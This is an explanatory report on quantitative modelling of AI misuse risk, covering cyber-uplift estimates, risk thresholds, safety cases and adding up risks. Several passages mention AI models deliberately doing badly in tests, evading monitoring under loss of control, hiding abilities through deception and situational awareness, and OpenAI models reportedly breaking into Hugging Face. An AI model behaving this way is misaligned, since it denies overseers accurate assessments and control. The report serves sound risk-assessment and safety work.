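In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics. They looked at about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept Cybench and BountyBench as indicators. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to find them.

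Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part in the main study. They estimated only one scenario, ransomware against a small or medium-sized company. Even this required 50 estimates from each expert, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, with ranges and reasons, and then a second round after a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

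The table gives the direction of the change in expected damage, compared with no AI, for attackers using the best AI of October 2025.

| Attacker | Target | Attack | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small firms, regional banks | Phishing, then altering an invoice | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Small organisations with valuable data | Theft of data and extortion | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Small and medium-sized firms | Stealing passwords to sell | Higher |
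| Group of about ten | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
| Group of about ten | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware | Higher |
| Group of about ten | Large companies | Ransomware | Lower |
| Leading state-level hackers | Mid-sized power company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Leading state-level hackers | Large power company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Top state cyber unit | Weapons maker | Espionage | Lower |

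The risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further when the analysts assumed an AI model that could do every task in the two benchmarks. But the nine scenarios aren't a representative sample of cyberattacks, because Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably.

The two falls are also doubtful. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. However, they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which can lower the average even if the most likely value rises. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the method calculates the average by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then dividing by six. If the baseline values are 1, 2 and 15, the average is 4. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 3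 but lowers the highest to 5, the average falls to 3.

The size of the increases depends heavily on who makes the estimates. In the one scenario both groups covered, the human experts estimated much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts often gave lower estimates for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, by up to 70%. These gaps multiply, so estimates 70% lower on all three would make the total about 37 times smaller. Murray and colleagues think the simulated totals may be too low, but the human ones could equally be too high, since nobody knows the true values.

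Both the human and the simulated experts made some odd estimates. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently overlooking it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI model, even though they had been told that this model could also do all the easier tasks.

The amateur phishing scenario had the largest increase with AI as of October 2025. The simulated experts attributed this to AI's ability to research victims and write personalized emails. That is plausible, but neither benchmark tests those skills, so the estimate relies on guessing how well an AI model writes emails from how well it finds and exploits software flaws.

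No single factor drove the increases across the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues also compared small and large targets to see whether AI would let attackers move on to bigger victims. They found little sign of this for ransomware. For power companies, the estimated number of attackers grew more for large targets than for small ones, but the estimated number of successful attacks grew less.

All nine models assume that attackers have full use of the AI, because determined attackers have so far been able to get around most safeguards. To account for better safeguards, Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the risk by the probability that an attacker gets access. This adjustment should apply only to the risk added by the AI, since attackers without access can carry on as before. In the invented hospital example, if half of the groups got access, the expected damage would be about $101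 million, which is halfway between the totals with and without AI, rather than half of $162 million.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but they think the results can help with comparisons, such as which defences to improve first. Such comparisons are reasonable for the ransomware scenario that human experts estimated. For the other eight, even the comparisons depend on a language model's judgement, which they have checked against human experts in only one scenario.

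### Costs and bands instead of probabilities

Google DeepMind has taken a different approach to cyberattacks, based on cost. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) used more than 12,000 real cases involving AI to choose typical attacks. As Murray and colleagues describe it, they then had experts identify the bottlenecks, defined as steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources. Finally, they measured how much AI reduced the cost of those steps. If an attack costs $100,000, and $60,000 of that is spent finding a way in, an AI model that halves the cost of this step reduces the total to $70,000.

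Costs are often easier to observe than probabilities. AISI could report what a run on Zero Energy cost, but no test measures the chance that a criminal group will succeed against a real company. Murray and colleagues concede that cost may be a simpler way to think about uplift, but they prefer probability because the cost of an attack mixes money, time and knowledge, which are hard to convert into one unit. To work out how much harm a lower cost would cause, the analyst also has to estimate how many more people would attack and how often they would succeed.

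Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) use broad bands instead of exact probabilities. Their method for AI risk assessment multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if they do. They place the likelihood in one set of bands and the severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, in another, then use a table to combine the two into one of ten risk levels. Britain's National Risk Register similarly plots bands of likelihood against bands of impact, so that the government can compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

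Bands suit risks that nobody can honestly put a figure on, but they can hide large changes. Suppose each band covers a factor of ten, such as $10 million to $100 million and $100 million to $1 billion. The invented increase from $40 million to $162 million would move the risk up a band, but the same fourfold increase from $20 million to $81 million would leave it in the same band. Murray and colleagues also find that Wisakanto's thorough way of listing hazards can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

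### Biology and loss of control

SaferAI expects its method to work for biological weapons and for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. So far it has tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, and the other two risks lack the long record of incidents it used to estimate the cyber baselines.

In a 2025 report on biological risk, Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI estimated how much the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise if AI made an extra 10% of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza. This approach separates AI's effect on people's abilities, which laboratory trials can investigate, from the resulting change in epidemic risk, which remains a matter of expert judgement.

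Even the measurable part can be very uncertain. If an analyst put the range from the laboratory trial described earlier into a risk model and changed nothing else, the estimated risk with AI would run from about a quarter of the baseline to more than two and a half times it.

Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the baseline. The limit is rather loose, though. If a kind of attack had not happened for 30 years, its true probability could still be almost 10% a year, because an event with that probability would have about a one-in-twenty chance of not happening in 30 years.

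Loss of control is even harder to model because this risk doesn't exist without AI, so there is no baseline. The number of human attackers also no longer applies. An analyst might instead count the AI systems in use, then estimate how often one would attempt something harmful, how often it would get past monitoring, and how much damage it would do. How often a system would attempt harm is a propensity, and benchmarks like Cybench measure only capability.

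If AI models deliberately do badly in tests, or testers fail to draw out their full ability, every estimate that uses the scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh every other source of uncertainty in their network once it is included. They haven't yet included it, so their ranges are too narrow even for cyberattack.

### How far to trust the numbers

The most common worry about such models is false precision. In the invented hospital example, if the true values of all six factors were 20% higher than estimated, the expected damage with AI would be $484 million instead of $162 million. If they were all 20% lower, it would be $42 million, barely more than the figure without AI. Errors usually cancel out to some extent, and the Monte Carlo simulation allows for this. But the simulation only includes the uncertainty that the experts report. If they all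 share a mistaken idea of how criminal groups work, the simulation will produce a narrow range around the wrong answer.

Rare disasters cause a similar problem. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will estimate $1 million. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates such risks, and recommend modelling extreme events separately.

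Proponents of quantitative risk models defend the use of numbers mainly because numbers make mistakes easier to find. Two experts who agree that AI will "significantly" help ransomware groups may not realise they disagree until one writes down 1.5 times the damage and the other writes down 10 times. A forecast of ten times the damage can also turn out to be clearly wrong, which should prompt a review of the risk model. This is a good reason to publish the estimates and let others criticise them, but a weaker reason to base a release decision on them before anyone has checked such a forecast.

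Checking forecasts against real crime will be difficult. In the cyber study, one model predicted that ransomware groups would carry out many more double-extortion attacks, in which they steal and lock a victim's files, once AI could do every BountyBench task. The increase should be large enough for security firms to notice. But Murray and colleagues report that Cl0p, a group once known for double extortion, increasingly steals files without locking them. If other groups do the same, the number of double-extortion attacks could fall even as AI makes the groups more effective.

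They would also like to predict the results of uplift studies, which would be a cleaner test. Hong and colleagues greatly overestimated how many people would succeed in their biology trial. If specialists can be that wrong about a study they designed themselves, the expert estimates in a risk model need checking in the same way.

Another objection is that the models leave out new kinds of attack. The method favours scenarios with precedents and, for simplicity, gives no probability to routes the analysts haven't listed. Murray and colleagues reply that new kinds of attack will probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. Seven months after they published this, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. None of the nine scenarios resembles this break-in, since all of them start with a human attacker. The reply may still be right about financial losses, because cybercrime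 costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year and one break-in adds little to that. It is less reassuring for anyone worried mainly about rare and very serious events.

The scenarios also leave out changes in defence because SaferAI assumes that attackers will adopt AI faster than defenders. This may be true in the short term, but the estimates would be too high if companies began using the same AI models to find and fix their own weaknesses.

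The data behind the baselines are also limited. Criminals don't publish their failure rates, and many victims keep quiet to protect their reputations. Statistics from different sources often disagree, and some are several years old. Murray and colleagues therefore give ranges and have experts review the figures, but a reviewer who sees a finished model may be swayed by its numbers. They suggest having several experts build models separately before comparing them, which would cost more.

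The last difficulty is that AI models outgrow the benchmarks. Even in 2025, turning a score into a point on the experts' curve took some guesswork. The best AI system on BountyBench had solved the tasks that SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. The analysts added up these ranks and concluded that the system was about as good as one that could solve the 14 easiest tasks. In effect, this replaced the three hard tasks it had solved with 12 easier ones it had not.

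The curve ends at an AI model that can do every benchmark task, so any stronger model gets the same risk estimate. Given the Zero Energy results at the end of 2026, the estimates for a model at that limit are probably a better guide than those for the AI of October 2025, but the human experts' estimates also varied most there. SaferAI hopes to extend the curve by combining several benchmarks into one measure of ability. Until then, moving to a harder test requires new estimates from the experts, which can take them up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario.

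## Risk tolerance, thresholds and safety cases

Deciding whether to release a model requires both an estimate of the harm and a judgment about how much harm is too much. In the invented hospital example, AI added $122 million a year to the expected damage from ransomware. One developer might find that intolerable, while another might accept it because of the model's benefits.

### Tolerances, risk thresholds and capability thresholds

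A risk tolerance is the highest level of risk that a developer or regulator has decided to accept. A developer might decide, for example, that its model may add at most $50 million a year to the expected damage from cybercrime.

A risk threshold is a level of estimated risk that triggers some action, and one risk tolerance can have several thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from the UK nuclear industry, where the annual risk of death that a plant poses to an individual member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. When a risk falls between two such thresholds, many industries require operators to keep it "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

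A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) cites Meta's example of "PhD level proficiency in biology", in a scenario where someone uses a model to develop biological weapons.

People often mix up the terms "risk tolerance", "risk threshold" and "capability threshold". Koessler and colleagues treat "risk tolerance" as another name for a risk threshold, and they point out that OpenAI's 2023 policy used "risk thresholds" for what were capability thresholds. The difference between risk and capability thresholds matters because a model can cross a capability threshold and still pose little risk, for instance if only a few vetted laboratories can use it. Koessler and colleagues found that most companies set capability thresholds by asking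 whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, but not how likely that was, which can make the thresholds too strict.

### How aviation uses a tolerance

American aviation has a clear risk tolerance. The Federal Aviation Administration's limit is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would fly 3 million hours in total and, at the limit, have one such failure about every 333 years. At the same rate of use, 25,000 aircraft would have one about every 13 years.

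Because the limit is per hour of flight, it allows more failures as people fly more. A limit per conversation with an AI model would likewise let the total harm grow as people used the model more, but a limit per year would not. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a year may suit AI companies because it matches the business cycle. But a biological weapon might take several years to develop, so the harm would fall outside the period.

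Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours before selling it, so engineers work out how reliable each testable part must be to meet the limit. Suppose an aircraft would crash only if three independent control systems failed in the same hour. If each system fails less than once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail together less than once in a billion hours (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000). Engineers can practically run a 1,000-hour test. As with the pumps and the flood, though, the calculation is wrong if the three systems share a weakness.

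### Turning a tolerance into pairs of thresholds

Campos and colleagues propose something similar for AI. The developer starts with a risk tolerance and uses a risk model to turn it into pairs of thresholds. Each pair has one threshold for a key risk indicator (KRI), such as a score on hacking tasks, and one for a key control indicator (KCI), a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. Once the AI model reaches the KRI threshold, the safeguards have to reach the KCI threshold.

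In one fictional example, a model that scores 60% on the Cybench hacking puzzles needs a certain level of protection against theft to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

The hospital example shows how the calculation works. Suppose the AI model that adds $122 million of expected harm a year can solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and the tolerance for added harm is $50 million. The safeguards must then remove at least $72 million of the added harm, which is 59%. Suppose a later model solves 70% of the tasks and would add $300 million. Its safeguards must remove $250 million, or 83%. The general formula is:

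share to remove = 1 − (tolerance ÷ harm added without safeguards)

Any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third. The table shows this with the same invented figures.

| What the developer knows | What follows |
|---|---|
| The tolerance is $50m and the model would add $300m | Safeguards must remove at least 83% |
| The tolerance is $50m and safeguards remove 70% | The model may add at most $167m before safeguards |
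| The model would add $300m and safeguards remove 70% | The developer is accepting $90m of added harm |

Campos and colleagues think that developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks and often have to take those safeguards as given, so the main thing developers can vary is the model's capability. If the safeguards can't reach the required level, development has to stop until they can. A developer that has never stated a risk tolerance still has one in practice, as in the $90 million case, but outsiders can't easily tell what it is.

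The KCI also has to measure protection against repeated attempts. A filter that blocks 59% of dangerous requests removes less than 59% of the harm, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 41% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries five times has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. To hold this attacker's chance to 41%, the filter would have to block about 90% of requests, and to hold it to 17%, as the more capable model requires, about 96%.

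Even a perfect filter can't stop someone who has stolen the model. Campos and colleagues therefore want separate control indicators for protection against theft and for safeguards on the deployed model. For very capable models, they would add a third kind to track evidence that the model itself won't cause harm. In early 2025 they knew of no method that could strongly guarantee this for large language models.

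The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of added harm. If the true figure were double the estimated $122 million, the safeguards would have to remove 80% of the harm, while if it were half the estimate, removing 18% would be enough. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods can't rigorously show that a given level of safeguards keeps the risk within the tolerance. They also ask for tests that put an upper bound on a model's ability, so that it can't cross a KRI threshold unnoticed. As Barnett and Thiergart argue, testers can't establish such a bound by observing a model's behaviour. A developer could allow for this by setting the KRI threshold lower than the risk model suggests, but would have to guess how much lower.

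Rough numbers may still be useful if the developer commits to them before seeing the test results, when it is under less pressure to release the model. The developer could also use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used in training, to predict which thresholds the next model will cross and prepare the safeguards in time.

### Should risk estimates decide?

Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply. They are more principled because they concern harm itself. A developer can also state them in the same unit for different dangers. Without them, it might set a capability threshold for cyberattack where the expected harm is $50 million and one for biology where it is $5 billion, and not notice the difference. Writing down an acceptable level of risk in advance also makes it harder for the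 developer to decide afterwards that whatever the tests found is acceptable.

Risk thresholds also let developers find the cheapest or most effective safeguards, which is useful because today's best safeguard may soon be out of date.

Risk thresholds are hard to apply because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There is little data on past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about hostile groups and weak points in national defences. Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes this easy. One remedy is to divide a biological attack into stages, from the idea to the release of the weapon, and ask different experts about each. This makes it harder for any one expert to skew the overall estimate, although the separate estimates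 may be inconsistent with each other.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, use risk models to work out the capability level at which a model would exceed that risk, and set the capability threshold there. For each new model, the company would rely mostly on the capability threshold, because it can measure capability more reliably than risk.

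If the risk estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the capability threshold will still be in the wrong place. But the company makes the estimate before it has a finished model waiting for release, and outsiders have time to criticise it.

Koessler and colleagues also say that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. Crossing one might oblige the company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more thorough tests. Campos and colleagues are stricter and would halt development whenever the safeguards fell short of the level that the risk model requires. The disagreement is largely about how far to trust the estimates. Koessler and colleagues have the better case while the estimates are as rough as those in the cyber studies. However, a company that treats a threshold as one consideration among many can always find another that outweighs it. Letting a regulator veto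 the release, which Koessler and colleagues mention as an option, would protect against this better than telling the company's own board.

### Who should set the tolerance?

Both papers say that regulators should ideally set the risk tolerance. The people who would suffer from a cyberattack or an epidemic mostly have no say in an AI company's decisions, and the company has a financial interest in a high tolerance. Airlines, for comparison, don't choose their own acceptable crash rate. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, also says that the choice requires public discussion and input from a wide range of people. Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want developers to consult the public, publish their own tolerances, and justify any large departure from the norms in other industries.

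Those norms vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found acceptable probabilities ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Some regulators are especially cautious about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident with 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Each tenfold rise in deaths makes the limit a hundred times stricter, so the regulator treats one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total number of deaths.

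Regulators have mostly set risk limits by copying those of other industries or by looking at risks people already accept, such as driving. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a proper cost-benefit analysis, because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. Shipping regulators have tried this, using company revenue as the measure of benefit. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery, and people would struggle to agree on how to weigh such benefits against deaths.

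### Absolute and marginal risk

A regulator that has chosen a figure must also say whether it applies to absolute risk, which is the total level of risk whatever its cause, or marginal risk, which is the risk a particular model adds. For harms that existed before AI, such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit marginal risk. They would express the limit as an amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

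The harm a model adds depends on the baseline. The $122 million in the hospital example is measured against a world without AI. If rival models with few safeguards already add $100 million, the new model adds only $22 million compared with a world that includes them, which is within the $50 million tolerance. The new model therefore needs safeguards that remove 59% of the added harm under the first baseline, but none under the second.

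A baseline that includes rival models makes some sense for a single company. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, withholding one more model may prevent little harm, and a careful company could lose customers to a careless one. But such a baseline allows what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose companies release four models in turn, and each adds $45 million of risk to the existing level. Every release stays within the $50 million tolerance, but together they add $180 million. Koessler and colleagues write that if companies also count the models they expect from rivals, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

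A fixed baseline, such as the world in 2023, avoids this but becomes less realistic as defences, criminal methods and other companies' models change. The Forum also warns that developers may be unable to keep to it without common standards. OpenAI's 2025 framework fell between a fixed and a moving baseline. If a rival had released a similar model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own, but only if it confirmed that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

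Marginal risk is the better guide to whether withholding one model would prevent harm, but it doesn't indicate whether total risk has become too high. Regulators are better placed to limit total risk because they can set rules for every developer, at least within their own country.

### Safety cases

A developer can also combine its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and they later spread to aviation, railways and other industries. The developer states a main claim, divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly, and lists the ways the argument might fail.

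Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) outline a safety case for cyberattack risk in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Its main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They divide this into a claim about familiar kinds of attack and a claim about new kinds. For the familiar kinds, the developer chooses the scenarios that demand the least ability from the model. In one, the model helps a person with no technical background find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model that can't give this much help is unlikely to make more demanding attacks possible.

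The developer then picks tasks that resemble the real work and tests the model on them, alone or with human users. New kinds of attack need a different argument, because the developer can't test for attacks that nobody has imagined. It instead shows that it would notice such an attack after release and respond in time. The table is a simplified version of the template, with a possible challenge to each claim.

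| Claim | Evidence | Possible challenge |
|---|---|---|
| The scenarios include the easiest ways to cause harm | Earlier research, expert advice | Experts overlooked an easier route |
| Hacking puzzles are a fair stand-in for real attacks | Expert opinion, experiments with people | Real attacks need other skills |
| The model can't raise a non-expert to apprentice level on the puzzles | Automated tests, trials with people | Testers didn't draw out the model's full ability |
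| The developer would notice a new kind of attack and respond in time | Monitoring, a plan for revising the safety case | The monitoring misses an attack unlike any before it |

These challenges, which safety engineers call defeaters, matter as much as the claims. Until the developer answers a challenge or openly accepts the remaining doubt, the challenged claim and every claim that depends on it are unsupported.

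This template relies on an inability argument, that the model couldn't cause serious harm even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument, in which the developer shows that a model has not crossed a series of capability "red lines", but does not claim that such a case would be sufficient. In cyberattack, this approach no longer works for the most capable models. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking abilities Critical, so it could hardly argue that the model lacks dangerous ones. It would have to argue that its safeguards prevent harm (a control argument) or that the model reliably behaves well despite its abilities (a trustworthiness argument). Both arguments need evidence that a capability test doesn't provide.

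### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the practice. In nuclear power and aviation, engineers begin the case during design, keep it up to date until the system is retired, and base it on a risk assessment. AI researchers have mostly written about arguments a developer would make once a model is finished. Feakins and colleagues compare this with calling an aircraft safe because it didn't crash in tests, when its safety comes from decisions engineers made throughout its development.

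They warn that a safety case can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise in approving a decision already made. To avoid this, they want developers to show what they did about each hazard during development, at release and afterwards. For weapons risks, a developer might explain that it couldn't remove all dangerous knowledge from the training data, so it trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added further safeguards because this training is imperfect. A named person, the risk owner, would then accept the remaining risk or pay for more protection.

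The criticism of the timing is fair, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template covers only release decisions. The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers understand why a wing holds, while AI developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does and so have to rely more on tests.

The principle of keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable also fits some AI risks poorly. Feakins and colleagues note that even a tiny chance of existential catastrophe would seem infinitely severe. They suggest the principle can handle this because a risk owner may stop when further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. But if the harm is infinite, no precaution is disproportionate. In practice, someone has to choose a finite value for the harm or a maximum probability, and either choice sets a risk tolerance.

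Safety cases may also bias the people who write them, because people who have to defend a conclusion may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Feakins and colleagues cite an alignment researcher, Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving outsiders the job of finding flaws and provides a checklist of common mistakes. One such mistake is giving "uplift" a stricter meaning in the main claim than in the claims below it, which would make a modest test result look like strong reassurance.

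### How doubt accumulates

Many safety cases work only if all the sub-claims are true, so small doubts accumulate. Suppose a case has ten independent sub-claims, and the developer is 95% confident in each. The chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

Barrett and colleagues applied this calculation to one part of the cyber template, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The seven days include one to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut down the model. The argument for this claim has seven components. With illustrative confidence levels of 60% to 90% for each component, overall confidence was 17%. To reach 95% overall, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult, and the claim is only a small part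 of the whole safety case.

Simply multiplying the confidence in each sub-claim can be misleading because the doubts may not be independent. If the same overworked team is responsible for detecting attacks and shutting down the model, both safeguards are likely to fail together. With ten sub-claims at 95% each, the overall confidence could be as high as 95% if every doubt has the same cause, or as low as 50% if no two doubts ever come true together. The lower figure comes from adding the ten doubts of 5%, a method Barrett and colleagues describe as very cautious.

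Multiplication also penalises thorough work, because a developer who replaces one vague claim with three precise ones may get a lower overall figure even though the argument has improved. But a developer can raise its confidence by finding separate arguments for the same claim. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is.

If a developer is 60% confident in its safety case, there is a 40% chance that the argument fails, but the model might still be harmless. Low confidence in the argument therefore doesn't imply a high chance of disaster. Barrett and colleagues compare the safety case's claim to a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine have been right 19 times out of 20, the 95% describes how reliable the forecasts are, not how much sunshine to expect.

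Barrett and colleagues found the numbers hard to estimate but thought that trying could improve a safety case. In their example, resolving a doubt about detection raised the overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving one about the shutdown raised it only to 20%, so the developer should probably investigate detection first. They leave open whether anyone can reach the confidence needed for the most serious harms. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose method they used, recommend such calculations mainly for less critical systems.

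### Using safety cases and risk models together

A safety case can set out the reasons for believing a risk model. Suppose a developer claims that, after safeguards, its model adds less than $50 million a year in expected harm. That follows if the model would add $122 million a year without safeguards and the safeguards remove at least 59% of that harm. The safety case would explain why the developer believes these figures and what could make them wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could ask for safety cases to check the reasoning behind companies' risk estimates.

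Goemans and colleagues use risk models to choose which scenarios to test, but they avoid setting a numerical limit on risk. In 2024 they thought linking test results to such a limit would suggest a precision that didn't exist. SaferAI has since published a method for linking the two, but its researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet, so the caution still seems justified. A developer can avoid a numerical limit and still use a risk model to see which claims would matter most if they were false.

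A risk estimate can also include doubts about the safety case. Suppose a developer argues that the chance of a major attack is 1% a year, but has only 60% confidence in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the developer thinks the chance could be 10%. The overall chance could be as high as 4.6% (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10%), and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Lowering it to 2% would require about 89% confidence in the argument. The 10% is the hardest figure to justify, because it applies when the developer has misunderstood the danger.

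A safety case for the whole model would have to combine separate cases for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control. Goemans and colleagues point out that this requires a further claim that individually acceptable risks are also acceptable together. They leave this claim outside their template and expect developers to rely on outside assessors, including governments, to support it. The claim can easily be false. A model that adds $49 million of expected harm in each of five areas would stay within a $50 million limit for each, yet add $245 million in total.

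## Adding up risks across harms, capabilities and developers

Separate limits on probabilities fail in the same way as separate limits on sums of money. Suppose a developer estimates that its new model has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe in each of four areas: cyberattack, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. The developer accepts 1% in each area, so the model passes all four assessments. But the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as high as 4% a year, and the developer hasn't decided whether that is acceptable.

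### From four small risks to one larger one

The total can't exceed the sum of the separate risks, and it reaches 4% only if two catastrophes never happen in the same year. If the four risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.99^4, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.99^4 = 3.9%

If a single cause would always set off all four together, the total is only 1%.

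| How the four harms are related | Chance of at least one per year | Chance of all four in the same year |
|---|---|---|
| Never in the same year | 4% | 0 |
| Independent | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| Always together | 1% | 1% |

Each row has the same expected number of catastrophes, four per century. The last row has the lowest chance of at least one catastrophe, but it could easily be the worst of the three because governments would have to deal with four catastrophes at once.

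The same arithmetic applies to developers. If ten developers each run a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe each year, the annual chance that at least one of them does is at most 10%, or 9.6% if the risks are independent. If each of the ten ran all four risks, the chance would be 33%, again assuming independence. To keep the total for ten developers to 1%, each would have to keep its combined risk to about 0.1%.

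These sums can be too high because of double counting. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue, has many overlapping entries, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out. A developer that listed a ransomware attack on a hospital under both cybercrime and critical infrastructure would count it twice. Risks from different developers' models can overlap too. If 20 criminal groups would carry out an attack with the help of any good model, a second good model may add few attacks.

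The sums can also be too low, because the 4% maximum applies only to the catastrophes that the four estimates cover. If an attack needs both hacking and chemistry, and each team of analysts leaves it to the other, neither team's 1% includes it. Ten developers who each study their own model may all overlook an attacker who uses two models together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the build-up of risk across the industry as an unsolved measurement problem, partly because many developers measure only the risk their own model adds.

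### Deaths, dollars and loss of control

Adding up the chances of "a catastrophe" treats very different events as equal. Analysts can instead add up the expected harm. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating and regulating AI risk, defines risk as the expected harm over a set period. Expected harms can be added whether or not the harms are independent, but they must all be in the same unit.

Which of two risks is larger can depend on the dollar value a developer places on a life, and no test of a model can help the developer choose that value. Suppose a model adds $122 million a year in expected damage from ransomware, as in the invented hospital example, and a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, or ten expected deaths a year. If the developer values a life at $10 million, the epidemic risk is equivalent to $100 million a year, which is less than the ransomware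 risk. At $15 million a life, it is equivalent to $150 million a year and is the larger risk.

Developers and researchers sometimes imply an exchange rate between human harm and money without discussing it. OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm, quoted in Andrew Maynard's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), covers events that kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. If OpenAI regards the two as about equally bad, it values each victim at roughly $100 million. Shevlane and colleagues set the same financial level beside tens of thousands of deaths, which implies about $10 million per death. Anyone who combined these categories into one total would have to put a price on human harm, though neither group was trying to do so.

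Loss of control is the hardest harm to convert into dollars. It could mean anything from a few days of repairing servers to people permanently losing the ability to correct AI systems. If an analyst values the worst outcome at $1,000 trillion and gives it a probability of one in a million, that outcome adds $1 billion to the expected harm. This is several times the cyber and biology figures combined, so the total would mostly depend on the analyst's guesses at that value and probability.

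### Capabilities that are dangerous together

Some abilities add little risk until a model has another one. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, gives the example of deception and situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise a test. Each may look manageable alone, but a model with both could hide its other abilities until after release. Grey and Segerie warn that a model could pass most safety tests and still have a dangerous combination of abilities that nobody had tested.

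Testing every combination of dangerous capabilities isn't practical. The nine that Shevlane and colleagues listed form 36 pairs and 502 combinations of two or more. A risk model can reduce the number to test, since most combinations don't matter in any plausible scenario, but then the tests cover only the combinations the analysts thought of.

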